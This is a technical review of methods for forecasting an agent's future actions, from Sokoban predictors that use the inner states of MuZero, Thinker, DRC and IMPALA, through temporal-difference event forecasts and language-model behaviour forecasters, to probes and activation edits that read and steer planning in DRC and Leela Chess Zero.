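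A joint output treats each complete sequence as one class, so it can directly represent the dependence between actions. *Tree-Based Dynamic Classifier Chains* (2021) predicts that methods of this kind will do comparatively well on exact matches. But the number of classes grows quickly with sequence length. Five Sokoban moves make 1,024 sequences, and ten make over a million. Even at five moves, 50,000 training examples provide an average of 49 per sequence, and 1,000 examples provide fewer than one. The output layer's structure also doesn't reflect that "up, up, right" and "up, up, left" begin the same way, so what the network learns about one carries over to the other only through the earlier layers they share.

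Action-by-action generation avoids the long list of classes. It uses the chain rule of probability,

$$q(a_1,\ldots,a_L\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{L}q(a_k\mid x,a_1,\ldots,a_{k-1}),$$

which holds for any distribution and assumes no independence. During training the network receives the true earlier actions as input, a method called teacher forcing, which *What Have We Achieved on Non-autoregressive Translation?* (2024) describes as the usual one for translation models that work word by word. When making a forecast, it receives its own earlier guesses instead. In the three-route example, once the network has forecast "up, up", it knows that "right" must follow. Earlier actions also carry information about states that the predictor can't see. If one switch controls several doors and the robot has turned left at the first, the predictor can learn that it will turn left at the rest.

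Choosing the most probable action at each step doesn't guarantee the most probable sequence. The agent in the earlier example goes left twice with probability 0.4, up then left with 0.3, and up twice with 0.3. "Up" is the more likely first action, at 60%, but choosing it leads to a sequence with a 30% chance and misses the one with 40%. With 1,024 possible sequences, the observer can score them all. Longer horizons usually call for beam search, which keeps several promising partial sequences instead of one. A wrong guess can also make later guesses less accurate, because the network trained only on correct beginnings. These later errors lower per-step accuracy but not exact-sequence accuracy, since the sequence was already wrong.

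### The Sokoban predictor

Chung and colleagues' predictor first runs the image of the board through a convolutional encoder, a network that detects local patterns. Its two convolutional layers, three residual blocks and two rounds of pooling turn the image into a grid of 6 by 6 positions with 128 numbers each. A linear layer compresses these 4,608 numbers to 128, and the network attaches the current action. The result goes into a three-layer Transformer encoder, which can relate several inputs to one another, and a final linear layer produces the forecast.

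In the basic version, the predictor receives only the current board and action. This gives the Transformer a single item to process, so its attention mechanism, which relates items to each other, is not useful. The predictor still uses a Transformer so that the same design can also take extra inputs, such as an agent's plan.

The researchers generated 50,000 transitions from each trained agent and trained the predictors on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or all 50,000. They used another 10,000 transitions to decide when to stop training and a further 10,000 for the final test. For each type of agent, they trained three agents and three predictors per agent, so each main result is an average of nine runs.

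When trained on all 50,000 transitions, this basic predictor reached 40% accuracy for MuZero, and access to the agent's plan raised that to 87%. If errors at different steps were independent, 40% would correspond to about 83% accuracy per step, so the predictor had learned a good deal about how the agent moves even without the plan.

Chung and colleagues describe a predictor that uses one linear layer for all five actions and doesn't feed earlier ones back in, which suggests that it predicts each action independently. In standard Sokoban, this need not limit a perfect predictor, because when only one continuation is possible, each step has one certain action and predicting the steps separately loses nothing. Independence matters while the predictor is still unsure, for example about which of three boxes the agent will go to first. Some of its wrong predictions could then combine actions from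 different plausible routes. Exact-sequence accuracy can't show how many do, because it counts them the same as any other mistake.

### What more data can repair

More recordings make the learned frequencies more precise. The estimate that the delivery robot turns left 70% of the time has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 independent days on record, and about 0.2 with 50,000. More recordings also add situations that a small log lacks. For a game like Sokoban, this probably matters more than the added precision, because the predictor has to work on levels that are not in its training data.

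The number of transitions overstates the variety in the log, because many transitions come from the same level. If every level ran to its 120-step limit, 1,000 transitions would cover only about 8 levels and 50,000 about 417. Agents that finish sooner get through more levels, but the examples are still clustered by level. The problem is worse for rare events. If an event follows within five steps in 5% of cases, a log of 1,000 transitions has about 50 positive examples. A single visit to the marked square can produce five of them, one for each of the five steps before it, so the predictor may be learning from as few as ten visits.

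Records of other agents can make up for having few records of the agent being predicted. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, the observer network was trained on many agents and then given zero to ten single moves by a new one. Its predictions improved with more moves, but they were sensible even with none. For example, it predicted that the agent would move away from the corners or consume the only object within reach. When agents resemble one another, a few observations of a new one may be enough to adjust a forecast that is already reasonable.

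More data can't raise accuracy above the predictability ceiling, and it may help only slowly where the predictor must reproduce a long calculation such as MuZero's search. It also doesn't fix a poor choice of output. In the three-route example, the true probability of "up" is two thirds at each step, so a larger log only makes the predictor more likely to output "up, up, up".

### Learning expected outcomes by temporal differences

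An observer can use temporal-difference learning to predict an average, such as the average total fuel a vehicle will use over the next ten steps, without waiting ten steps to see each total. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts this with Monte Carlo learning, which has to wait until the end of the episode for the total.

Ordinary temporal-difference learning has no fixed horizon. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, add one by keeping a separate estimate $V^h$ for every horizon $h$. After each transition, the update is

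$$V^h(S_t)\leftarrow V^h(S_t)+\alpha\big[C_{t+1}+\gamma V^{h-1}(S_{t+1})-V^h(S_t)\big],\qquad V^0=0,$$

where $C_{t+1}$ is the quantity that the observer wants to add up and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The one-step estimate learns from what happens next, the two-step estimate learns from the one-step estimate, and so on. No estimate learns from itself. This removes a feedback loop that can make ordinary temporal-difference learning diverge when it uses a neural network and data from a different policy. It costs one estimate per horizon, which is negligible for five steps. Without discounting, $V^3-V^2$ is the amount expected at exactly the third step.

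Temporal-difference learning can also reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose two corridors lead to the same junction, and the log has 10 trips along one and 990 along the other. Estimating the chance of a left turn from the quiet corridor by counting uses only 10 trips and gives a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Temporal-difference learning passes the junction's estimate back to both corridors, so all 1,000 trips count and the error is about 1.4 points. If the corridors led to separate junctions, the quiet corridor's estimate would still rest on 10 trips. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) analyses finite Markov chains and finds that the reduction in error can be very large or nonexistent, depending on how much the paths overlap.

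A fixed horizon alone isn't enough for event forecasts, which are not sums. A modified update gets around this by no longer counting after the first occurrence. If $F^h$ is the probability that the event happens within $h$ steps, then

$$F^h(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[g(S',A')+(1-g(S',A'))\,F^{h-1}(S',A')\big],\qquad F^0=0,$$

where $S'$ and $A'$ are the next state and action. For an agent with a 20% chance of reaching a tile at each step, this gives 20%, then 36%, then 49%. *Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency* (2024) uses a closely related idea to predict how long it will be until an event, by treating the event as a state that the process never leaves. Action sequences obey a similar rule: the chance of five given actions is the chance of the first times the chance of the other four from there, averaged over the possible next states. With a horizon of five, however, the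 true answer arrives so soon that the only reasons not to wait for it are shared data and recordings made under another policy.

Ruggeri and colleagues use fixed-horizon learning to estimate the chance of an event at each future step, a method they call Temporal Policy Decomposition. They tested it on a simulated taxi that uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic on each move. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast showed the taxi probably picking up its passenger at step 4 or 5 and dropping them off at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it showed the taxi refuelling first and picking up the passenger no earlier than step 18. An observer would struggle to guess this threshold from watching the taxi.

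The researchers checked the forecasts against exact probabilities, which they could calculate because the world was small. For actions that the policy chose, the typical error was about 2 percentage points or less, but the largest error was between 12 and 28 points, depending on the event. For actions that the policy would not have chosen, the largest error was 78 points. The researchers call the forecasts reliable, which is fair on average but not for every state. Like independent outputs, the step-by-step format also doesn't show which events occur together. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast includes some chance of refuelling and a large chance of an early drop-off, but it doesn't show that these belong to different trips, one with early traffic and one without.

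Expected outcomes can also be learned without temporal differences. In *CrystalBox*, Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024) forecast the future rewards of two network controllers, one that picks the quality of streamed video and one that sets the sending rate of an internet connection. They replayed recorded network conditions with the fixed policy in control, added up the rewards that followed, and trained a neural network to predict the totals by ordinary regression. Some replays began with an exploratory action before the policy took over, so the neural network also learned what would follow from actions the policy wouldn't choose. This method needs a simulator. When only a log made under a different policy is available, temporal-difference learning has the advantage, because it uses one recorded step at a time and takes the next action from the policy being studied.

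Patel and colleagues forecast parts of the reward separately, such as picture quality and time spent stalled, and used the forecasts to warn of large drops in performance. Their predictor detected most long video stalls with few false alarms, while two methods that sampled possible futures from past network records missed every long stall. It also produced forecasts in under 10 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 250 for the sampling methods. They note that these controllers receive an informative reward at every step. In a maze or chess, where rewards are rare, the reward totals would vary much more and the regression would need more data.

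### Forecasting how a language model will behave

The external models in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, called Behavior Forecasters, learn in the same supervised way. They read one finished run of a language model (the prompt, the reasoning and the answer) and predict properties of the model's behaviour rather than a sequence of actions.

One of these properties is rerun consistency, the chance that another run would give the same answer. To obtain labels, the researchers ran the model 10 times on each prompt. If $c_i$ of $n$ valid runs gave the same answer as run $i$, the label for that run is

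$$\frac{c_i-1}{n-1}.$$

If seven of ten runs answer A and three answer B, each A run matches six of the other nine and scores 0.67, while each B run matches two and scores 0.22. The average score is 0.53, which is also the share of pairs of runs that agree. By the bounds for reruns given earlier, the best possible accuracy in guessing the model's answer to that prompt is between 53% and 73%.

The other property is counterfactual sensitivity, which measures how much the answer depends on one part of the prompt. The researchers removed that part, ran the model 10 more times, and used the relative drop in how often the original answer appeared as the label. If the answer fell from 90% of runs to 30%, the label is 0.67. If it became more common, the label is 0. They kept only prompts on which at least 70% of the original runs agreed, so that ordinary variation between runs wouldn't hide the effect.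 Prompts in the logic dataset had about 145 usable parts each, so labelling one prompt took roughly 1,450 extra runs.

The forecaster begins as a copy of the target model with a new output layer, and training adjusts the whole copy. The researchers compared it with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were given the same runs but no training on the task. They also tested two simple signals from the target model, the probability it assigned to its final answer and its attention to each part of the prompt while writing that answer. The scores below are Spearman correlations, which are 1 if the forecasts rank every case correctly and around 0 if they are no better than chance.

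| Target model and property | Behavior Forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Simple signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, counterfactual sensitivity | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.690 | 0.160 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, rerun consistency | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 | 0.129 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, counterfactual sensitivity | 0.653 | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.016 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, rerun consistency | 0.740 | 0.224 | 0.267 | 0.206 |

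The forecaster outperformed the larger models in every comparison, using less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computing power per forecast. Its lead on OLMo's counterfactual sensitivity was small. Its advantage on rerun consistency came mostly from the logic questions, where it scored 0.627 and the larger models scored 0.069 and 0.245. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better than the forecaster on fact-checking questions (0.607 against 0.580), and the forecaster scored only 0.140 on mathematical word problems. Its rankings were much weaker on datasets left out of its training, until the researchers trained it further on them.

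Starting from the target model's weights clearly improved the predictions. With the same architecture but random initial weights, the correlation fell from 0.723 to 0.534 for counterfactual sensitivity and from 0.568 to 0.477 for rerun consistency. The researchers attribute this to the copy already having internal representations suited to the model's reasoning text. But a randomly initialised network has not learned any language, so this comparison shows the value of pretraining in general. Testing whether the weights have to come from the target model would require starting from a different trained language model of similar size. Freezing the copied weights and training only the output layer gave lower correlations than training everything, with 0.245 for counterfactual sensitivity and 0.475 for rerun consistency. All of these comparisons come from single training runs, so the smaller differences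 may be noise.

Removing the reasoning text lowered the correlation for rerun consistency from 0.568 to 0.316. For counterfactual sensitivity, it fell only from 0.723 to 0.714, although the researchers describe the loss as substantial for both. A forecaster that sees the prompt and the answer can apparently infer most of what the answer depended on without reading the model's reasoning.

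## Giving the predictor the agent's inner state

A predictor that sees only the board and the current action has to infer where the agent is heading. An agent that looks ahead before it moves has already computed much of this, and its inner state contains the result. Chung and colleagues gave the predictor part of each agent's inner state as an extra input. They trained predictors with and without this input on the same recordings and compared their accuracy to measure how much it helped.

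### The favoured path of a tree search

Before each move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures. The root is the current state, each branch is an action, and the node at the end of a branch is the state that the world model predicts after that action. The search goes down the tree from the root many times. At each node it takes the branch with the highest score, which in simplified form is

$$Q(s,a)+c\,p(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

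Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average return so far below that branch, $p(a\mid s)$ is the probability that MuZero's network gives the action before any search, $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ are the numbers of earlier visits to the node and the branch, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is large for plausible actions that the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as the search tries them more often. At the edge of the tree, the search adds a new node, and the network estimates how much reward will follow from there. The search uses that estimate to update the averages along the path back to the root, then begins the next descent. When the search budget runs out, the agent takes the most visited action at the root.

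Following the most visited branches down from the root gives a path of actions. The first is the move the agent is about to make. The second is the action the search rated best from the model's predicted next state, using the same network and scoring rule that will choose the agent's next real move. The path therefore resembles a forecast of the agent's actions, although the search produces it only to choose the current move.

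MuZero may not follow this path, because it searches again from scratch at every step and the new search can pick a different action. The later actions on the path also rest on much less searching than the first. Suppose the search makes 100 descents, and 60% of the visits to each node continue along its most-visited branch. About 60 descents then support the current action, and the next five actions have about 36, 22, 13, 8 and 5. When the agent reaches the last of those steps, it will choose its action with a full search that looks several steps further ahead, and that search may show that a box push that seemed fine after 5 visits blocks a corridor.

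The forecast can also be wrong when two sequences of moves are nearly tied. When "up, left" and "left, up" lead to the same square, one order may get only a visit or two more than the other in the search, and the next search can easily reverse that. The forecast is then wrong even though the agent carries out the same plan.

Chung and colleagues gave MuZero 100 simulations per move but counted each step through a node as one simulation. That budget allows only about 20 descents through five nodes each, so the end of the favoured path may depend on one or two visits.

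### What the predictor received from each agent

The predictor processes its input as a sequence of items. The first is always the current board and action, and the others come from the agent's inner state.

| Agent | What the researchers added | Items in the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | The most visited path: five imagined steps, each with a state, action and reward | 6 |
| Thinker | All imagined rollouts and a numerical summary of the tree | About 20 |
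| DRC | The hidden state at every internal tick | 5 |
| IMPALA | The output of the last convolutional layer | 2 |

The researchers left out MuZero's less visited paths because a tree search usually produces many. Thinker needs only a few rollouts, so they could include them all. They also included them all because an observer generally can't tell in advance which rollout Thinker will act on. Thinker learns during training how to turn a search into a move, whereas MuZero uses a fixed rule.

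In the paper that introduced Thinker, Chung, Anokhin and Krueger describe how the agent builds those rollouts. At each imagined step, it chooses an action for the world model to simulate and decides whether to jump back to the current real state and start another rollout. It has to jump back after reaching a depth of five, since the model may be inaccurate further ahead. Each path from the root gets a predicted return,

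$$g=\hat r_0+\gamma \hat r_1+\cdots+\gamma^{n}\hat r_n+\gamma^{n+1}\hat v_n,$$

which adds the predicted rewards along the path to an estimate $\hat v_n$ of what follows after its end. The tree summary lists the mean return, the best return and the number of visits for each action available at the root and at the node the agent is currently examining. It also contains the model's own estimates for those two nodes, and it usually comes to fewer than 100 numbers.

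One of their illustrations shows a trained agent imagining four rollouts that push different boxes toward targets, then following the third for its next five real steps, probably because that rollout had a high predicted return. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show why Thinker's rollouts could be useful to a forecaster. However, with a maximum depth of five, a rollout that begins with the current action includes only the first four of the five actions to be predicted, so the predictor would have to infer the last one from where the rollout ends.

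DRC produces no rollouts to give the predictor. The researchers used its hidden states because Guez and colleagues had proposed that these contain plans. They counted four ticks per move, numbered 0 to 3, although the network runs only three rounds of computation, so tick 0 is presumably the memory carried over from the previous move.

For IMPALA, the researchers chose the final convolutional layer as a compromise between early and late layers. Early layers may do little more than process the image, while the last ones may keep only the information needed to choose the current action and estimate future reward.

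These inputs differ in form as well as content. MuZero's path lists the same kinds of actions that the predictor has to forecast, so the predictor can do well by learning to copy five of them. DRC's hidden state is a grid of unlabeled activations, so even if it held the same plan, the predictor would first have to learn to decode it using at most 50,000 examples.

### Results for action forecasts

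When the predictor was trained on 50,000 transitions, access to MuZero's plan raised its exact-sequence accuracy from 40% to 87%, averaged over the nine runs. If errors at different steps were independent, this would correspond to per-step accuracy rising from about 83% to about 97%.

Because the game and the agents' choices were deterministic, chance can't explain much of the remaining 13% unless MuZero's search itself had a random element. Replanning probably explains a good part of it. Chung and colleagues don't report how often MuZero carried out its favoured path, which would be a natural baseline. If the path alone were right 85% of the time, the trained predictor would have added almost nothing to it, whereas a figure of 60% would mean the predictor had learned a good deal about when the agent changes its plan.

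The researchers give exact figures only for MuZero and plot the results for the other agents. Thinker's gain was similar to MuZero's. This suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on a hand-written search procedure, since Thinker learned both how to plan and how to use its plans.

Chung and colleagues describe the results for the other two agents inconsistently. According to the paper, the inner state moderately improved predictions for both DRC and IMPALA. Their slides call the improvement moderate for DRC and minimal for IMPALA, and describe this as consistent with how much each type of agent plans. The paper's wording doesn't support a difference between DRC and IMPALA, so it doesn't support the neater pattern in the slides, in which the inner state always helps the predictor more when the agent plans more.

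The error bars don't settle the matter, because the paper describes them in three ways: as the standard deviation across three predictors in the main text, as two standard errors across nine runs in the caption, and as one-sigma bars in the checklist. For nine runs, two standard errors are two thirds of a standard deviation. The nine runs are also not independent, since each group of three shares an agent. These problems don't cast doubt on a gain of 47 percentage points, but they could affect a comparison between two modest gains.

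The four agents also differ in skill, which makes it harder to credit planning alone for the differences between them. When Chung, Anokhin and Krueger compared learning curves after 20 million steps, Thinker solved 88% of levels and DRC 80%, while the other methods, including IMPALA, solved at most 21%. MuZero did better in the forecasting study than in that comparison because the researchers gave it Thinker's world model, but IMPALA was probably still a weak player. An agent that gets stuck may repeat itself or wander, and its inner state may contain little about the future because it has not learned to play well. Training IMPALA until it matched DRC's solving rate would separate the effect of skill from that of the agent's design.

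### The marked tile

The inner state improved event forecasts only when it contained an explicit plan. For MuZero and Thinker, it clearly raised the F1 score for visits to the blue tile. It made no difference for DRC or IMPALA, even though it had improved forecasts of their actions.

Chung and colleagues suggest that DRC and IMPALA ignore the tile because it doesn't affect their reward. Nothing in training favours keeping its colour in the later layers, and dropping it may free capacity for representing walls and boxes.

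MuZero and Thinker were trained on the same rewards, but their plans include the boards that the world model predicts. Thinker's usual training emphasises the features of a board that matter for choosing actions and estimating rewards, so the model could have lost the meaningless blue tile. To keep the tile on the predicted boards for the forecasting study, the researchers added a second training signal that penalised any difference between the predicted and the true image. They didn't tell the model which event they would later forecast, so the approach could work for events that nobody thought of while training the agent, as long as the model reproduces whatever the event involves.

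The missing tile is probably not the whole explanation for DRC and IMPALA, because the predictor still received the current board, which showed the blue tile. It also needed the agent's route, and the improved action forecasts suggest that the inner state carried some information about that. But to use this information, the predictor had to decode the route from the inner state and compare it with the tile's position on the board. A board predicted by the world model already shows both the agent and the tile.

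Better action forecasts can also leave event forecasts almost unchanged. Suppose an agent is about to go up, up, left, left, left, and the predictor without the inner state forecasts up, left, up, left, left. The action forecast is wrong, but the two routes share four of their five squares. The forecast about the blue tile is therefore wrong only if the tile is on one of the two squares the routes don't share. If the inner state mostly corrected mistakes of this kind, action accuracy would rise while the F1 score barely changed.

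An agent's inner state may be little help to anyone who wants warnings about events outside the agent's reward. For example, a self-driving car trained without any penalty for frightening cyclists may have no internal feature that corresponds to a frightened cyclist, so reading its hidden layers would add little to a forecast of whether it will frighten one. Chung and colleagues think agents with explicit models have an advantage here, because developers can train the model to represent features that the reward function leaves out.

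### Other choices of inner state

The researchers repeated the experiment with different parts of the inner state, in case their first choices had been unlucky. The results were mostly similar.

Giving the predictor MuZero's three most visited paths instead of only the top one made its event forecasts slightly less accurate. The researchers think the top path may already be enough. The other two also show the agent on squares it will probably never visit, which could cause false alarms if the predictor doesn't learn to discount them.

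For DRC, giving the predictor only the hidden state at the last tick worked about as well as giving it the states at all ticks. Either the last tick already contains what the predictor can use, or the predictor failed to use changes in the state from tick to tick. The original choice to use only the last tick therefore probably didn't leave out anything important from the earlier ticks.

For IMPALA, the researchers compared using only the last of the network's three residual blocks (groups of convolutional layers) with using all three. Using all three made event forecasts slightly better. Their explanation is that the lower blocks still encode the blue tile's position, as one would expect if the network discards irrelevant details gradually.

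But the predictor already had the board, so the lower blocks can't have added new information about where the tile was. If the improvement is real, it must be because the lower blocks represented the position in a form that was easier to use. Although small, this result shows that an agent's inner state could improve a forecast without containing any plan.

### Stored plans or useful features

Chung and colleagues offer two explanations for the gains in forecasting DRC's and IMPALA's actions. The agents may store plans in their activations, and the predictor learns to read them. Or the activations may describe the current situation in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw image.

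The second explanation is that access to IMPALA's last convolutional layer spares the predictor some of the learning needed to interpret the board, which could help even if the agent doesn't look ahead. During its 25 million transitions of training, IMPALA's network had to learn to recognise walls, boxes, targets and blocked corridors. The predictor's own image encoder starts untrained and sees at most 50,000 transitions, 500 times fewer. Any network that had learned to interpret Sokoban boards well might help in the same way, including one that had never chosen a move.

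The hidden state may also help the predictor because DRC's memory reflects the whole episode so far. If the agent is between two boxes and has spent the last six steps walking away from one, it is probably heading for the other. A predictor could learn this from a trace of recent positions in the hidden state, even if DRC didn't represent its future moves. Giving the predictor the last few boards as well as the current one would test this explanation. If the hidden state then no longer improved predictions, it had probably helped by recording the past.

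The experiment compares accuracy with and without the inner state, and accuracy would rise under any of these explanations. For IMPALA, collecting more data wouldn't show which is right. Its layer is a fixed function of the board, so a large enough predictor with enough examples could learn to compute anything in the layer from the board, whether that is a plan or a good description of the walls. In both cases, the gain from adding the inner state would shrink toward zero.

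Swapping inner states between agents would be more informative. The researchers had three IMPALA agents, trained from different random starting points. They could run one agent's network on the boards that a second agent faced, and give those activations to the second agent's predictor. If the activations only describe the board well, they should help almost as much as the second agent's own. If they contain the first agent's plan, they should help less when the two agents would choose different routes. This test could still mislead, because agents trained the same way may often make the same plans.

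Chung and colleagues leave the question to research on how the networks work internally. No one appears to have directly replicated their experiment. The closest extension is by Bush and colleagues, who trained probes to read plans from a DRC agent's memory and found that the agent stores these plans square by square. Such plans are a plausible source of at least part of DRC's gain. However, their agent had trained for 250 million transitions, ten times as many as the DRC agents in the forecasting study, so it may have developed clearer plans.

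## Reading future actions from hidden activations

A forecaster can read a list of moves directly from MuZero's search, while DRC produces only activations. Access to these activations improved forecasts of DRC's actions, but that doesn't show whether they contain its future moves or just describe the board well. Several research groups have looked for future moves in the activations of DRC and other networks that have no search procedure.

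### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that reads a stated fact from a network's activations. Researchers run the agent, save its activations $g$ at every step, and label each step with what the agent went on to do. A linear probe then gives each possible answer $k$ a score,

$$l_k=w_k\cdot g,$$

and turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the probe's weights $w_k$ and leaves the agent alone.

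Chung and colleagues' predictor could do a lot of its own computation on the agent's inner state. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of the activations, so if it succeeds, they must already encode the fact it predicts in a form that needs little further computation.

Bush and colleagues probed a DRC agent for two facts about each square of the Sokoban board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can also be "never". The labels depend on the rest of the episode, so the researchers could assign them only after it ended.

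Their smallest probe has 160 weights and takes as input only one layer's 32 activations for the square being predicted. They trained it on 3,000 episodes and tested it on 1,000 others. To check that the probe wasn't computing the answer itself, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, and it did far worse. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input improved the raw-board probe a lot but the activation probe hardly at all. The agent apparently stores what will happen on a square in that square's activations.

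### Decoding and use

A probe can forecast an agent's actions from information the agent doesn't use to choose them. Suppose a delivery robot turns left when a certain door is open. The building manager props that door open on warm days, and the robot measures the temperature only to manage its battery. A probe that reads the temperature from the robot's activations would forecast left turns quite well. But if someone edited those activations, the robot would still turn based on whether the door was open.

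This may not matter to a forecaster, at least until the manager changes their habits, but it does matter for the claim that the agent stores a plan and follows it. To test that claim, researchers edit the activations so that the probe's output changes, let the network continue running, and check whether the agent's behavior matches the new output.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, make the smallest edit that raises the probe's score for a chosen answer to a set level $\alpha$. If $h$ is the activations and $p$ the probe's weights for that answer, the new activations are

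$$h'=h+\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\;\alpha-h\cdot p).$$

For a direction probe, the researchers also set the scores of the other answers to zero. If $\alpha$ is too low, the edit may do nothing, and if it is too high, the agent may start moving at random. A change in behaviour is therefore good evidence only if it is the specific change the researchers intended.

### What the DRC probes found

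Taufeeque and colleagues trained their DRC agent for 2 billion steps, 80 times as many as in the forecasting study. They tested their probes on hard levels and left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. The causal scores in the table are the share of cases in which the agent acted in line with the edit.

| What the probe predicts | F1 (%) | Causal effect, average (%) | Causal effect, best case (%) |
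|---|---|---|---|
| Direction a box will move from a square | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction the agent will move from a square | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The best-case column counts a success if the agent followed an edit toward any of the three alternative directions. It was included because the agent often did not follow edits that would have led to an obvious dead end, such as pushing a box against a wall that the box would later have to leave. If the edits had simply made the agent move at random, it would have matched a single requested direction 25% of the time and at least one of three about 58% of the time. The box probe's success rates are well above both figures, while the agent-direction probe's are well below them, so edits with the latter mostly left the agent on its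 original course.

The next-box probe decodes information from the agent's activations but gives little control over its actions. It predicts slightly better than the agent-direction probe, yet editing the activations to change its prediction redirected the agent in only 5.5% of cases. The agent may still use this information. The edits changed activations only at the square that held the box, target or agent, so activations elsewhere still encoded the old plan and may have counteracted the edit.

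In their headline result, Taufeeque and colleagues report that the box probe predicts box moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Their plot includes only moves that happened and shows how far in advance the probe predicted them correctly, so it omits pushes that the probe predicted but the agent never made. The F1 score of 86.4% accounts for both missed moves and false predictions. The probe produces a map of arrows showing which way boxes will leave each square but not when, so it doesn't directly forecast the agent's actions. To get the agent's next five moves from the map, a forecaster would also need to know which box the agent will push first and how it will walk to that box.

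Bush and colleagues got much stronger control over the agent's own movements. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. To steer it onto the long route, they added the probe's "never" weights to the activations along the short route, and the weights for the desired direction at the start of the long route. This worked 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer, in levels where the agent had to walk the long way. In levels where it had to push a box the long way, it worked 56%, 73% and 81% of the time in the three layers. Random weights of similar size worked about 30% of the time in the walking levels and between 4% and 32% in the box levels, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Each set of 200 levels came from only 25 designs, rotated and reflected.

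The two studies disagree less than their numbers suggest, because they tested different edits on different levels. Bush and colleagues repeated their edit along the short route at every step, on simple levels designed to have two routes. Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square at a time on hard levels, where the agent's movements mostly depend on its upcoming box pushes. In toy levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent-direction probe could determine which of two equally good routes the agent took. It had less influence when many routes were open, while the box probe still guided the agent. DRC seems to plan its pushes first and then plan its walking around them.

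### How DRC extends a path

In their 2025 paper on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could often read parts of DRC's plan from individual channels, without a probe that combines many activations. DRC has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. The researchers inspected them all and identified 59 that hold parts of the plan. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

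To test the labels, they erased what individual channels carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. The solving rate fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 path channels, by 41.3% when they did it to a random 37 of those channels, and by 10.5% when they did it to the 37 other channels. They also edited the channels to redirect the agent, which worked 86.3% of the time for box movements and 53.2% for agent movements, compared with best-case scores of 82.5% and 20.7% for the earlier probes. They conclude that probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The agent-movement result fits this explanation well, but for boxes the probe was nearly as good as editing the channels.

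Direct access to the channels also let them see how the plan gets there. DRC updates each square with convolutional kernels, small sets of weights that combine the values on neighbouring squares. For the "box right" channel, a simplified version of the update along one row is

$$r_{\text{new}}(x)\approx f\big(a\,r(x-1)+b\,r(x+1)+\text{turns}+\text{objects}\big),$$

where $r(x)$ is the channel's value in column $x$, $a$ and $b$ are positive weights, and $f$ stands for the rest of the layer's computation.

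The $a$ term extends a path forward. A box pushed right off column $x-1$ lands on column $x$, where the agent can push it right again. The $b$ term extends a path backward. If a box has to leave column $x+1$ to the right, it may first have to arrive there from column $x$. The turn term adds values from the channels for other directions. Its weights are smaller, so a path usually continues straight until something blocks it. The object term comes from the image of the board and starts paths at boxes and targets.

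Suppose a box is in column 1 and its target is in column 6 of the same row. The agent has to push the box right from each of columns 1 to 5. The object term first activates columns 1 and 5. One update then activates columns 2 and 4, and the next activates column 3, which completes the path. The $a$ term would also extend the path into column 6, but the target contributes a negative value there that prevents this.

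Negative values also let the network abandon a bad path. When a path runs into a wall, the value at the wall's square turns negative, and the same kernels carry the negative value back along the path until an alternative becomes stronger. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive in one level, the network planned a path straight through it. If two directions compete for the same square, their channels suppress each other until one dominates. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both paths stayed active.

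In another test, multiplying the extension kernels by 1.4 enabled the agent to solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. This is hard to explain if the kernels don't build the plan. The researchers also found the kernels and the competition between directions in four other networks they had trained from different starting points.

### Look-ahead without memory

DRC can build its plan over several steps because it has memory. A network without memory has to start from scratch with each new board, but it may still compute future moves while computing the current one.

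In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a convolutional network without memory, to play Sokoban. A probe that predicted box directions from the activations of all layers together reached an F1 of 84.5% and predicted about 80% of box moves correctly 50 steps in advance. The best single-layer probe reached an F1 of only 63.9%, so different layers probably hold different parts of the plan.

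IMPALA, the memoryless "non-planner" of the forecasting study, is also a convolutional network, so its activations may have contained some future moves. The predictor received only the last convolutional layer and could have missed many of them. The comparison with the ResNet is loose, though, because the ResNet had 80 times as much training, and the evidence for its plan comes from decoding its activations rather than editing them.

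*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) provides causal evidence from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The full engine searches through possible games, but the study used only the network that takes one board as input and outputs a probability for each legal move. This network has 109 million weights and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

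The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 or so that Leela solved and a weaker version of it didn't. They used a probe on Leela's activations to predict where the player's second move, the third move of the solution counting the opponent's reply, would land. The probe named the correct square 92% of the time, while the same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. The comparison shows that the accuracy didn't come from the probe alone, but not whether the activations stored the move itself or just a generally good description of the position.

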